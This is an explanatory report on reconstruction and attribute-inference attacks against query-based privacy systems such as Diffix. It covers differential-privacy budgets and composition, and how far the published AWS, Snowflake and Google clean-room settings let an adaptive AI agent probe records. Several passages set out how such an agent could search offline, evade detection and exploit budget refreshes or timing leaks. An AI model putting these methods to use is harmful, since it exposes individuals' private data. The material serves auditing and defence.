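Diffix's designers had made differencing harder by restricting exclusions. Queriers could no longer exclude a value of an attribute if most people had a unique value for that attribute. For other attributes, they could exclude only the 200 most common values, and only those shared by at least ten people. The designers also changed how Diffix generated dynamic noise and added noise to the total count.

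When Stevanoski and colleagues sent their old queries to the repaired system, accuracy on Adult and Census fell by more than eight percentage points. A new search recovered about three of those points, but results varied by five points or more between runs, so the recovery is only suggestive. The variation indicates that the repairs protect some attributes much better than others, and they hardly helped on Insurance.

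The repairs helped most in a further test on Census, where three of the five attributes were numerical. They reduced accuracy with richer queries from 84.0 percent to 67.2 percent, even with a new search for attacks. This halved the querier's advantage over guessing. A later version, Diffix Elm, bans filter conditions. This blocks every known attribute inference attack on Diffix, but Elm loses most of its usefulness for general analysis.

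### Searching on copies

Almost all of this work takes place before the querier contacts the real system. The querier needs the system's software, or an imitation built from public information, but not the secret seed that generates the real noise. The querier also needs data that resembles the real table, which in the experiments was a separate part of the same dataset. And the querier must know that the target is in the table and know enough facts to single that person out. (QueryCheetah can also look for attacks that test whether someone is in the table. With simple queries, these were right 74 to 79 percent of the time.)

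Nobody can download AWS's clean room service, but a querier could open an account and load invented tables. Running the whole search there would be slow. With 729 possible queries and QuerySnout's 3,000 simulated tables, the program may need about 2.2 million answers per target. If the service bills at least a minute for each answer, collecting them one at a time comes to more than four years of computing. It would be cheaper to imitate the service on an ordinary computer and check a few cases on the real service. A published threshold is easy to imitate, but undocumented rules are harder. An attack found on a poor imitation may fail on the real service.

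Only the finished set of queries goes to the real system. These experiments used 100 queries per person, but QuerySnout was still right 69.3 percent of the time on the Adult dataset with 10.

A query limit is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the data provider also knows how much each answer reveals. A cap of 100 queries would prevent a querier from reconstructing a table of 10,000 people, but it would allow a full attack on Jane. The cap still limits bulk attacks, since a separate set of 100 queries for each customer would total a million queries.

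The offline search also leaves little for the provider to notice, because the real system logs only the final queries and none of the failed attempts. Gadotti and colleagues recommended watching for suspicious patterns, suspending accounts, charging for each query and limiting the number of conditions. They conceded that a careful attacker could vary the wording and mix the queries with harmless ones over a long period.

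QuerySnout and QueryCheetah both choose all their queries before seeing any answer from the real system. Creţu and colleagues thought attacks would probably become more accurate or efficient if they used earlier answers to choose later queries. An AI agent could do this by running the search on copies of the system, sending ten queries to the real one, and then searching again using the answers.

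### Auditing before release

A data provider can run the same search before letting anyone query the data. *Towards AI-based auditing of privacy risks in privacy-enhancing technologies*, a keynote abstract from a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes using AI to strengthen known attacks and discover new ones. Stronger attacks give a better estimate of the risk, so a provider is less likely to release statistics that only seem safe.

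The provider is in a better position than an attacker because it has the real software and the real table. It can also test a worst case in which the querier knows the whole table except for the target's hidden value. Under that assumption, QuerySnout's accuracy rose from about 78–80 percent to 88–92 percent against Diffix, and reached 97–99 percent against TableBuilder. The provider should search again after each repair, because replaying only the old queries would have made Diffix's repairs look more effective than they were.

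An automated search can miss the best attack, so a search that finds nothing does not show that a system is safe. Creţu and colleagues demonstrated this, perhaps unintentionally, on a simple system that lets the querier divide a total privacy budget ε among the queries and adds more noise to queries with a smaller share. For ε = 1, the attacks that QuerySnout found were right 63 to 64 percent of the time. The best possible attack is a single query that lists all the known facts about the target and uses the entire budget. Its true answer is 0 or 1, and the noise moves the result to the wrong side of one half about 30 percent of the time, so the attack is right about 70 percent of the time.

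QuerySnout had trouble finding this because it started with the budget spread over ten queries, and the answers were too noisy for the classifier to learn much from them. An audit based on QuerySnout alone would have underestimated the leak, especially where the noise was largest. At ε = 5 and ε = 10, QuerySnout came within about 1.5 percentage points of the best attack.

The programs also depend on people to define what they search. To use QueryCheetah on a system with a different query language, someone has to write a new generator of random queries and decide how to extend the language in stages. Writing redundant conditions requires everyday knowledge, such as the fact that 23-year-olds are rarely retired. A language model could plausibly supply the generator, the stages and the everyday knowledge, and could write the imitation of the query system from that system's documentation.

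In *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems*, Ecoffet, Rehn-Sonigo and Couchot (2025) compared leading query sanitization systems on the usefulness of their answers, their speed and their privacy guarantees. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) is about language models that write and run database queries, and points out that conventional access controls may miss private information that leaks gradually over many queries.

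## What a differential-privacy budget guarantees against an adaptive agent

Unlike an automated search for attacks, differential privacy offers a proof that also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. It limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any answer. A number, ε, sets this limit, and a privacy budget is the total ε a querier may use before the service refuses further queries. The protection depends on the size of that total and on what the service counts against it, so two services with privacy budgets can protect people very differently.

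### One person's effect on a count

Take two tables that differ by one person. A service satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without the person),

and the same holds with the two tables exchanged. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10.

The Laplace mechanism achieves this for a count by adding noise z with probability density (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|). The density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of one away from it. Suppose 40 people, including Jane, bought a product and the service returns 43, so the noise was 3. Without Jane the count would be 39, and the noise would have to be 4 to give the same output. Noise of 3 is e^ε times as likely as noise of 4. The two noise values differ by one for every possible output, so Jane's presence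 changes the likelihood of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 for ε = 1 and 14 for ε = 0.1.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise, so the ratio grows with distance from the true count. With σ = 4, noise of 3 is 1.24 times as likely as noise of 4, while noise of 20 is 3.6 times as likely as noise of 21. No single ε bounds the ratio for every output, but outputs with large ratios are rare, so the definition adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes δ as the probability that the privacy loss is much worse than ε.

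Privacy loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio for the output that the querier actually received. With Gaussian noise it averages ρ = 1/(2σ²) per count. The same ρ is the cost of the count in the accounting method of *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), where the costs of successive counts simply add up. A standard formula converts a total ρ back into ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The first term is the average loss, and the second allows for the chance that the loss is higher than average. The loss has a standard deviation of √(2ρ), and for a δ of one in a million, the second term equals about 5.3 standard deviations.

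### The most a querier can conclude

Suppose a querier thinks it equally likely that Jane did or did not buy the product. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities in the two cases. Under ε-differential privacy that ratio is at most e^ε, so odds of 1 to 1 become at most e^ε to 1, and the querier's confidence can reach at most

e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

If the querier starts with a different probability p, the ceiling is e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

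| ε | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88.7% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 99.9% |

These are worst-case limits, which allow for a querier who already knows everyone else's record and asks only about Jane. Some methods reach the limit. In randomised response, the service reports Jane's true value with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite value otherwise, so a querier who starts from even odds reaches the limit exactly. The Laplace mechanism comes close. The best attack on the budget-splitting system that Creţu and colleagues tested was right about 70 percent of the time at ε = 1, where the limit is 73 percent.

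Rogers and colleagues base their proofs on a theorem about randomised response. For any two tables that differ by one person, someone who has only the output of randomised response can simulate the output of any ε-differentially private method by adding randomness of their own. However the agent designs its query, the answer therefore reveals no more about Jane than one randomised response with the same ε would.

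The guarantee also holds however the agent analyses the answers afterwards, whether by linear programming or a language model's reasoning, as long as the analysis uses only those answers. A provider who relies on ε therefore has to worry about how large ε is, rather than how capable agents will be next year, as it would if it relied on a limited query language.

### Guessing a whole column

Real queriers usually know less than the worst case assumes, and they may want many people's values at once. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) worked out what ε implies for such queriers. In their model, each person's record is drawn independently from a distribution that the attacker knows. The attacker sees the service's output and scores one point for each person it guesses correctly.

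The formula above gives a ceiling on the probability of a correct guess about each person, where p is the chance that the guess would have been right without the output. If one coin is tossed independently for each person, with that person's ceiling as its probability of heads, the theorem guarantees that the attacker's score is no more likely to reach any given number than the count of heads is. The ceiling depends heavily on p. At ε = 17, an attacker would recover a random nine-digit number with a probability of at most 2.4 percent, although the same ε allows near certainty about any single digit.

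One experiment compared the theorem with an actual attack on a table of 100 artificial people, modelled on a US household survey. The service released noisy counts for every combination of three attributes, with a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in 100,000. The attacker knew every column except one and tried to fill it in.

For the column that records sex, guessing without the counts was right for 56 percent of people, and the attack raised this to 65 percent. The theorem's upper limit was 84 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The formula explains that limit fairly well. With a starting accuracy of 56 percent and ε = 1, it caps the chance of a correct guess at about 78 percent per person, and 100 independent guesses at that rate will occasionally include 84 correct ones.

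For most columns, the theorem's upper limit was at least 80 correct values out of 100, because most columns are easy to guess anyway. The limit is more informative when the attacker has to recover several columns together, since guesses at whole combinations are rarely right. At ε = 3, the attack beat guessing when few columns were missing, but not when more than five were missing.

Swanberg and colleagues think the gap between 65 and 84 percent exists both because the theorem is loose and because the attack is weak. Their attack recovered entire columns from counts without noise, but it combined noisy counts poorly with what the attacker already knew. A provider who sets ε by what current attacks achieve is therefore assuming that attacks won't improve.

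### Adding up the cost of many queries

Composition rules give the total privacy loss over many queries. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, so 20 queries at ε = 0.05 each give a total of ε = 1.

The ε values still add up if an agent chooses each query after reading the last answer. The probability of a whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of the agent's questions, each given the answers so far, and the probabilities of the service's answers. The privacy loss depends on the ratio between the probability of the exchange with Jane in the table and its probability without her. The agent sees only the answers, so given the same earlier answers, it is equally likely to ask each question in both cases, and those probabilities cancel. That leaves one ratio per answer, each at most e^ε, so their product is at most e raised to the sum of the ε values.

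*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) states that a provider gets no better bound by assuming that the queries are independent.

Basic composition assumes that every answer is as revealing as it could possibly be, and always in the same direction. In practice some answers point towards Jane having bought the product and others point away from it. If each query costs a small ε, the loss from one answer lies between −ε and +ε, and its average is at most about ε²/2. The total behaves like a random walk with a slight upward drift. Over k queries, advanced composition therefore gives a total of about

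ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε²/2,

with a probability δ that the loss is worse. For 10,000 queries at ε = 0.01 each and a δ of one in a million, this comes to 5.8, while basic composition gives 100. For ten queries at ε = 0.1 it gives 1.7, which is worse than the basic total of 1. Both bounds are valid, so the provider can use whichever is smaller.

The random-walk argument also holds for adaptive queries. It relies only on each new answer's average privacy loss being at most about ε²/2 given everything that came before, which is true whatever the agent asks next.

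### When the agent also sets the price

Both rules, in their usual form, assume that someone fixes the number of queries and the ε of each one beforehand. An adaptive agent chooses them as it goes. It might run many rough counts at ε = 0.01 each, find a promising group, and use the rest of its budget on one precise answer. It might also stop early. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps querying until an answer passes some threshold, so nobody knows in advance how many queries there will be.

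Two tools limit or track privacy loss when an agent chooses each query based on earlier answers. A privacy filter is given a total budget at the start, checks the privacy loss from each query before the service answers it, and halts the exchange before the total loss exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and reports a running upper limit on the loss so far, which must be valid whenever the agent decides to stop.

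Simply adding up the ε values works for both. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) states that if the sum can never exceed a set total, whatever answers come back, then everything released together satisfies differential privacy at that total.

The advanced formula cannot be applied directly to the privacy parameters that the agent happened to choose, because it describes a random walk at a time fixed beforehand. Rogers and colleagues consider an adversary who watches the walk and stops as soon as it rises above the formula's limit. This is unlikely at any one moment, but the adversary can wait through many. They proved that an odometer must therefore use a looser bound, with a gap that grows extremely slowly, as the square root of log log n for a table of n people. The gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is.

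A filter can avoid the penalty because it knows the target from the start. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, found one that matches advanced composition, constants included. It lets the exchange continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + Σε²/2

stays within the budget, where Σε² is the sum of the squared ε values, counting the next query. Their idea was to measure the length of the walk by this sum and ignore the number of steps.

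With a budget of ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the squared ε values of the individual answers may sum to about 0.035. The agent could receive 349 answers at ε = 0.01, or one at ε = 0.1 and 249 at 0.01. The guarantee would be the same even if it chose between these plans halfway through. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) proves that an equally simple filter is valid for Gaussian noise. Each count adds 1/σ² to the running total, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so halving σ quadruples the amount added.

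Unlike the auditors whose refusals leak information, these filters look only at the costs of the queries, which the agent already knows.

### Tighter accounts can fail

The simple formulas overstate some privacy losses, so a provider might want to track them more exactly, for example by combining the full range of possible losses for each query and comparing the result with the budget. This method is safe if the limits on each query's privacy loss are set beforehand. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) reports that it fails in general when the querier chooses those limits along the way.

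*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains when and why an agent that adapts its queries can do more damage than any fixed plan the filter would allow. After the first answer, several next queries may fit the remaining budget, and which of them would do the most damage can depend on what that answer was. An agent can choose its next query based on the answer, while a querier with a fixed plan must use the same one whatever the answer is.

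The exact filter is safe for every budget only if the permitted queries, alone and in combination, can always be ranked from less to more revealing. Gaussian counts can be ranked this way, but the full family of pure ε-differentially private queries cannot, even though basic composition still works for them. When the exact filter fails on an (ε, δ) budget, both parameters worsen by at most a polylogarithmic factor. The guarantee therefore does not collapse, but a provider that promised ε = 1 could no longer truthfully advertise that value.

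In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) warn that natural-looking rules for stopping according to the answers can break the privacy guarantee, because the moment of stopping is itself a clue about the data. Such rules are attractive because they can allow more queries. If most answers reveal nothing and about one in 100 causes a privacy loss, a filter that uses the answers can continue until the first loss, typically for about 100 answers, while one that uses only the queries must stop much sooner because the loss may already have happened. A provider should therefore be suspicious of a service that extends an agent's budget because its answers so far "turned out harmless".

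### A separate account for each person

The filters above deduct every query from everyone's privacy budget. A count of buyers in Leeds reduces the budget of customers in Bristol as much as that of customers in Leeds, although the Bristol customers' records cannot affect the answer.

*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) shows how to track privacy loss separately for each person. With Gaussian noise, a count adds 1/(2σ²) to the privacy loss of each person counted and nothing to anyone else's. Once someone's loss reaches the budget, the service leaves that person out of all later answers and continues to answer queries about the others.

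Suppose the budget is again ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶, and each count has noise with σ = 100. A shared account allows 349 counts in total. If the customers live in 50 separate regions and each count covers one region, individual accounts allow at least 349 counts per region, or 17,450 in total, without weakening anyone's protection.

A reconstruction attack that uses random groups gains much less. Each buyer falls into about half of the groups, so after roughly 700 counts buyers start to drop out and the counts fall towards zero. The agent can notice this, but the privacy proof covers it because the effect of the dropouts is part of what the method releases. Honest analysts also receive the shrinking counts, and Feldman and Zrnic promise accurate answers only as long as few people have used up their budgets.

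Each person's remaining budget has to stay secret. A count of buyers reduces Jane's budget only if she bought the product, so displaying what remains would reveal whether she bought it.

### Agents that pool their answers

Suppose a provider gives two agents a budget of ε = 1 each, and they share what they learn. The answers they receive all come from the same table, so the ratios multiply as before and their combined budget is ε = 2. Starting from even odds, the maximum confidence they can reach about Jane rises from 73 to 88 percent. With five agents, it is 99.3 percent.

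Privacy budgets add up more slowly when the noise is Gaussian. If ten agents each use up ε = 1 with a δ of one in a million, their combined ε is about 3.3 at the same δ. That still raises the ceiling to 96 percent.

The agents' ε values add up even if the agents don't plan together. Rogers and colleagues had in mind many analysts who work on one dataset and coordinate only loosely. If one company ends up with the agents' logs, the combined ε applies to what it can learn, whether or not anyone intended this. Separate budgets protect even less if a querier can open more accounts.

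A provider can prevent this by counting all queriers' privacy loss against one budget per table. The agents' series of queries may well overlap. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) covers this case, and according to Regehr and colleagues, overlapping exchanges need no larger budget than consecutive ones, even when the queriers choose their privacy-loss parameters as they go. However, one busy agent can use up the shared budget for everyone.

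Privacy loss doesn't shrink over time either. A vendor's budget refresh resets the recorded loss to zero, but the querier keeps the old answers. If the querier uses up twelve budgets of ε = 1 on unchanged data, the overall guarantee is ε = 12.

### The price of 2,050 counts

In Cohen and Nissim's simulation of an attack on 100 records, 2,050 counts with noise of σ = 4 were enough to recover about 99 percent of the values. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, each count costs ρ = 1/(2 × 4²) = 1/32. The whole attack costs

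ρ = 2,050/32 ≈ 64.

For a δ of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, and the conversion gives

ε ≈ 64 + 2√(64 × 13.8) ≈ 124.

The factor e¹²⁴ has 54 digits, so the upper limit on the querier's confidence is effectively 100 percent. An exact calculation for the normal distribution lowers ε to about 117, but the limit is still effectively 100 percent.

A large ε does not by itself prove that an attack will work. Swanberg and colleagues point out that some real deployments have an ε so large that the formal worst-case guarantee is nearly meaningless, yet the best known attacks fail once the attacker knows a little less than the worst case assumes. Here an attack did work, and the provider would have had ample warning from the accounting. Even one count with σ = 4 uses slightly more than ε = 1 at this δ.

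Now suppose the provider wants to answer all 2,050 counts within ε = 1. The conversion formula then allows a total ρ of 0.0175. Since ρ = 2,050/(2σ²), the noise has to be

σ = √(2,050/(2 × 0.0175)) ≈ 242.

The exact calculation needs about 190. Both figures are larger than the number of records, so a query about a group of 50 people could easily return 300 or −150.

That much noise stops the attack. At best, 2,050 random groups leave an error of 2σ/√2,050, or about 11, in each recovered value, although the value itself is only 0 or 1. Suppose the agent already knew the other 99 values and used every query on Jane. The 2,050 answers would then separate her two possible values by √2,050/242, or 0.19 standard deviations. Starting from even odds, the agent would guess her value correctly about 54 percent of the time. This is far below the 73 percent that ε = 1 permits, because with Gaussian noise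 only rare answers bring a querier close to that limit.

The same noise would be acceptable on a large table. Among a million customers, an error of 242 is 0.02 percent of the total, and each customer has the same guarantee. On a small table, the provider must allow far fewer queries, accept a larger ε, or give unusable answers. With σ = 10 and ε = 1, for instance, the filter would permit three counts.

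### Leaks that the budget doesn't count

The budget limits how much Jane's own record can add to what a querier could learn from everyone else's. Noisy counts can still show accurately that most people in her town and age group bought a certain medicine. Differential privacy deliberately permits inferences about Jane from such facts, because people run the queries to learn about groups. A company could therefore draw damaging conclusions about a person or a neighbourhood without exceeding any budget.

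Correlated records are harder to classify. Suppose Jane's household has four members who always buy the same things. A change in Jane's value then changes a count by four, because the others' values change with hers. In the worst case, a budget of ε = 1 gives ε = 4 for what the household has in common, and the ceiling rises to 98 percent. With Gaussian noise, ρ grows with the square of the group's size, so a household of four has 16 times the loss of one person. The theorem of Swanberg and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that people's records are independent.

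Privacy loss can multiply in a similar way when one person has several records. A table of purchases might have 30 rows for Jane, and a service that protects each row at ε = 1 could give her as little protection as ε = 30. To prevent this, the provider has to define the protected unit as a person, and either limit how much each person can add to a result or increase the noise to match. The provider also needs an identifier that reliably groups Jane's rows, because the service may treat her as two people if she has two loyalty cards. If a second company holds the same purchases in another clean room, its budget adds to the first.

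Software can also break a guarantee that is mathematically correct. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a poorly implemented noise generator may produce some outputs only when the true count is 40 and others only when it is 39. One such output reveals which of the two counts is true, whatever ε the documentation states. The guarantee also fails if the service compares a minimum aggregation threshold with the exact count.

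Testing can expose some of these faults. Swanberg and colleagues note that an attack that scores above their theoretical limit is evidence that the service does not deliver the claimed ε.

Finally, a service can leak information through how long a query takes and how much of the budget it uses. For example, a query might run a slow calculation only on rows that match Jane's description. The noise hides her effect on the count, but the query takes noticeably longer if a matching row exists. Haeberlen and colleagues showed in 2011 that such attacks worked against differentially private query systems of the time, and that the remaining budget can also reveal information if the amount a query uses depends on the data. To prevent these leaks, the service has to make running times and budget use independent of the records, for example by giving every query a fixed time and substituting a default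 value when the time runs out. Otherwise, an agent that measures the service's response times could learn Jane's value from a single query, even though the service recorded almost no privacy loss.

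## What the settings of AWS, Snowflake and Google allow a querier to ask

The proofs behind differential privacy hold for any ε, so someone has to choose its value, along with the thresholds and caps on queries. AWS, Snowflake and Google publish the values their customers can choose, which show how much an agent could ask without breaking a rule. These values are not evidence that anyone has attacked the services, and the vendors can change them at any time.

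### Exact answers or a privacy budget

A data provider on AWS has to choose between a minimum aggregation threshold and differential privacy, because AWS does not support the two together. A threshold gives the querier exact answers about large enough groups, while differential privacy gives noisy answers until the privacy budget runs out.

AWS accepts thresholds from 2 to 100,000 people. Providers can also set a different threshold for one output column or exempt that column. AWS does not enforce the threshold on a plain count over a single table with no grouping or join.

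Exact totals allow differencing at any threshold well below the size of the table, so the risk of reconstruction depends largely on how finely the querier can filter. By default, AWS accepts only plain columns inside a sum or a count, but a provider can allow any expression for a trusted partner. The querier could then add up the salaries from one postal code in a query that covers many more people, and the query would still meet the threshold.

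The provider can also restrict filters. In AWS's *Comparison controls*, the provider lists the columns that a querier may compare with a fixed value. If the provider sets a threshold but no list, queriers can filter on every column except the one that identifies people, so they can still exclude someone by postal code and age band, as with Jane. AWS recommends allowing filters on columns such as campaign numbers and avoiding age bands.

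Queriers may always compare a column with true, false, zero or a blank, whatever the list contains. AWS reasons that nobody can vary these fixed values to target a person. That is right for one column, but a table with many yes/no columns still lets a querier choose among many groups.

The querier usually also brings its own table. To measure how many customers two companies share, the service joins their tables on a customer identifier, and the querier decides which people its own table includes. AWS's *How differential privacy helps unlock insights without revealing data at the individual-level* argues for differential privacy with the example of an advertiser who adds or removes users one by one and compares the results to find out which of them saw an advertisement. A list of permitted filters doesn't prevent this, because the advertiser changes its own table and needs no filter.

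Providers who prefer exact answers can at least limit how often queriers analyze a table. In October 2025, AWS (2025) introduced data access budgets, which cap the number of analyses per day, week or month, over the table's lifetime, or both. According to AWS's *AccessBudget*, use of a table is unlimited unless the provider configures a budget.

An access budget counts analyses, though, and one analysis can return many numbers. A query that groups customers by region and age band might return 500 exact totals and use one unit of the budget. A cap of 100 such queries would then allow 50,000 totals, and would easily permit the two sums that exposed Jane's salary.

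### What AWS's privacy budget pays for

AWS providers who choose differential privacy set ε and the amount of noise added per query. AWS's *DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* permits any whole number from 1 to 20 for ε and anything from 10 to 100 users for the noise. The noise is measured by the number of users whose contributions the provider wants to obscure.

Together the two numbers determine how many aggregates, such as sums or counts, the querier may request. AWS gives the provider a preview of the maximum number of each type at the chosen settings (*DifferentialPrivacyPreviewAggregation*).

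Suppose the noise setting is the standard deviation of the error in a count of users. The table below gives a rough idea of how many counts the extreme settings would then allow. One column is for Gaussian noise with a δ of one in a million, and the other is for Laplace noise, with the ε values added up.

| Privacy budget and noise | Counts, Gaussian noise | Counts, Laplace noise with simple addition |
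|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, 10 users | 3 | 7 |
| ε = 1, 100 users | 349 | 70 |
| ε = 20, 10 users | 880 | 141 |
| ε = 20, 100 users | about 88,000 | 1,414 |

These are estimates, not AWS's figures, and in the last row they differ by a factor of about 60, so a provider should rely on the preview.

Still, the choice of ε makes a large difference in the Gaussian column. Raising it from 1 to 20 multiplies the number of counts the querier can request by about 250. If the querier uses them all on random groups, the error left in each recovered yes/no value falls from about 11 to 0.67. On a table split evenly between yes and no, rounding the recovered values would then be right for about 77 percent of people, up from 52 percent. A querier who already knew everyone else's value and used the whole privacy budget on Jane would guess hers correctly 93 percent of the time, up from 54 percent.

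The noise setting determines how many answers share the same total leak, and so how large a table the querier can attack, but it doesn't affect these percentages. Reconstruction needs several times as many counts as there are people, so 880 counts might be enough to attack a table of a few hundred people, and 88,000 a table of perhaps 20,000.

According to AWS's *Differential privacy policy*, the provider can raise the privacy budget at any time but can't lower it once the querier has started, so a budget set too high by mistake is hard to correct. The provider can add more noise later, but at the same budget this only lets the querier run more aggregates.

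AWS applies a single privacy budget to all the protected tables in a collaboration, because the same people may appear in several of them. A querier therefore cannot use up one table's budget and move on to the next. But each collaboration has its own budget, so if a provider uses the same table in two collaborations and the queriers share their answers, the ε values add up.

On AWS, the member who receives the results can't use differential privacy for its own tables, and a query can't join tables from two providers that both have it switched on. A bank and a retailer that both wanted differential privacy therefore could not let a third company analyse their combined data.

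AWS says it also limits the text of a query under differential privacy to 8 kilobytes, compared with 500 kilobytes for ordinary queries on its Spark engine. If customer codes are 64 characters long, a querier can list only about 120 of them. A short formula can still select thousands of people, as in the attack on Diffix, but the privacy guarantee holds for both kinds of query.

### The part of the software that AWS has proved correct

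A faulty noise generator can break a mathematically sound privacy guarantee, and AWS has done more than most to prevent this. Its clean rooms draw their noise from SampCert, a program proven to sample random numbers from the correct distribution. The proof assistant Lean has checked every step of the proof.

The proof covers only the noise. SampCert also contains verified versions of differentially private queries, but AWS had not deployed them when *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) appeared. The existing query code is part of a heavily optimised database and is harder to replace. A provider therefore still has to trust unverified software to calculate how much one person can change an answer and to track the privacy budget.

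### Snowflake's default limit of 233

Snowflake protects a table by attaching a privacy policy to it. The policy determines which privacy budget a user's queries count against. It can also exempt a user, who then receives exact results. According to Snowflake's *Using privacy policies for differential privacy*, the service doesn't track the privacy loss from an exempt user's queries.

Snowflake's default privacy budget has a limit of 233, according to *CREATE PRIVACY POLICY*, and each aggregate uses 0.5 of it by default, according to *ALTER PRIVACY POLICY*. If 233 is the total ε, one person's record may change the probability of some outputs by a factor of up to e²³³, a number with 102 digits, so the budget provides no useful worst-case guarantee. Any real protection comes from the noise in each answer and the restrictions on queries.

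Snowflake defends its defaults as a reasonable balance between privacy and usefulness. It argues that academic settings are more conservative because they guard against a theoretical attacker with unlimited computing power and access to every dataset except the one under attack.

That fairly describes the worst case in the definition of differential privacy, but not Cohen and Nissim's attack on Diffix, which needed little more than a laptop and a list of client numbers. A better argument for Snowflake is that known attacks achieve less than ε allows, as Swanberg and colleagues found.

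It isn't obvious how many aggregates a budget of 233 allows. At 0.5 each, it would allow 466. In a worked example in Snowflake's *Querying data protected by differential privacy*, an analyst who hasn't run any queries has an estimated 996 aggregates left, although each one adds 0.6 to the total used. At that rate, the budget would run out after 388.

Snowflake may be using a tighter composition rule for its estimate. With a δ of one in a million, the advanced composition formula allows about 1,150 aggregates at a privacy loss of 0.5 each, which is close to Snowflake's 996. But Snowflake also gives "about 1000" for a maximum privacy loss of 1 per aggregate, which doesn't fit the formula. To find out how many queries an agent can run, a provider should check the number remaining in its own account.

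An aggregate can also return more than one number. In the same worked example, a query for two counts per state uses the same amount of privacy budget as a query for two counts over the whole table. With 50 states, the first query returns 100 noisy counts and the second returns two. This is sound because each person belongs to one state and so affects only one of the 50 numbers in each set. Repeated queries use more of the budget, even when they are identical, so an agent can't average away the noise without using budget.

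Snowflake also gives analysts a range that contains the true answer 95 percent of the time, so they can judge how noisy the answer is. Its sample output is a count of 50 with a range of 35 to 75, roughly what noise with a standard deviation of 10 would produce. An agent could use these ranges to give more weight to precise answers when it reconstructs the records. Providing the ranges isn't a flaw, because differential privacy doesn't depend on keeping the amount of noise secret.

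The settings above belong to Snowflake's general differential privacy feature. In Snowflake's clean rooms, differential privacy is optional, and some standard templates use it. Customers can save money by switching it off for a whole account, which involves stopping a background task. Snowflake says that if someone later enables it again for a clean room without restarting that task, it "will appear to work, but will no longer be secure". An agent with permission to configure clean rooms could make this mistake as easily as a person.

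### A week's budget in six hours

Snowflake's documentation includes a sample policy with a limit of 300 and a maximum cost of 0.1 per aggregate. If the costs simply add up, that allows

300 / 0.1 = 3,000 aggregates

before the service refuses further queries. With the advanced composition formula and the same δ as before, it would be about 39,000, so 3,000 is a cautious figure.

Snowflake warns that even basic queries on protected tables take at least 7 seconds, because the service has to work out how much noise to add. An agent that sends one aggregate per query and waits for each answer therefore needs at least

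3,000 × 7 = 21,000 seconds,

or 5 hours and 50 minutes. Two aggregates per query would halve the number of queries, though more complex queries take longer.

The budget refreshes every week by default. Few analysts would write 3,000 queries in that time, so the limit has almost no effect on them. An agent could use up the budget in one night, but the wait for the next refresh would hardly hinder it.

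The other vendors' speed limits are no stricter. By default, AWS lets an account run five SQL queries at once in its largest region and two elsewhere. If each query took a minute, five at a time would come to 7,200 a day. Under its *Ads Data Hub Policies*, Google reserves the right to slow down an advertiser that sends more than 10 queries a minute to its advertising clean room, so an advertiser could send 14,400 a day without exceeding the limit. These limits protect the vendors' computers from overload and can't be relied on to protect records.

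Snowflake calculates how much noise a query needs before running it. If the data changes in between, the amount of noise may be wrong, so Snowflake advises providers to update their tables when analysts can't run queries. Providers could do this in the middle of the night if the analysts are human, but if an agent runs queries around the clock, they would have to block its access during each update.

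### The same rows with twelve budgets

A budget refresh in Snowflake lets analysts run more queries on old rows as well as new ones, though they may already have learned a great deal about the old rows. Snowflake's *Working with privacy budgets* justifies the refresh on the grounds that analysts haven't learned anything about rows that have just arrived, which is true but doesn't apply to the old ones.

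AWS warns more bluntly that its own monthly refresh allows "arbitrary amounts of information to be revealed" about rows that a querier keeps asking about, and it tells providers to avoid the option if the same rows will stay in use.

Suppose a provider chooses ε = 1 with a monthly refresh, and an agent uses up the budget every month on rows that never change. The ε values add up, so after a year the overall guarantee is ε = 12. The table shows the highest confidence the agent could reach about Jane's value, starting from either even odds or a 5 percent chance that she bought the product.

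| Monthly budgets used | Total ε | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| 12 | 12 | above 99.99% | 99.99% |

After one month, the guarantee prevents the agent from concluding much about an unusual purchase. After six months, it hardly limits what the agent can conclude, even though the provider's screen has shown a setting of ε = 1 throughout.

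These are worst-case limits, and an actual agent would probably learn less. With Gaussian noise, twelve budgets of ε = 1 at a δ of one in a million combine to an ε of about 3.6, not 12. An agent that used all of them on counts about Jane, and knew everyone else's value, would guess hers correctly about 63 percent of the time.

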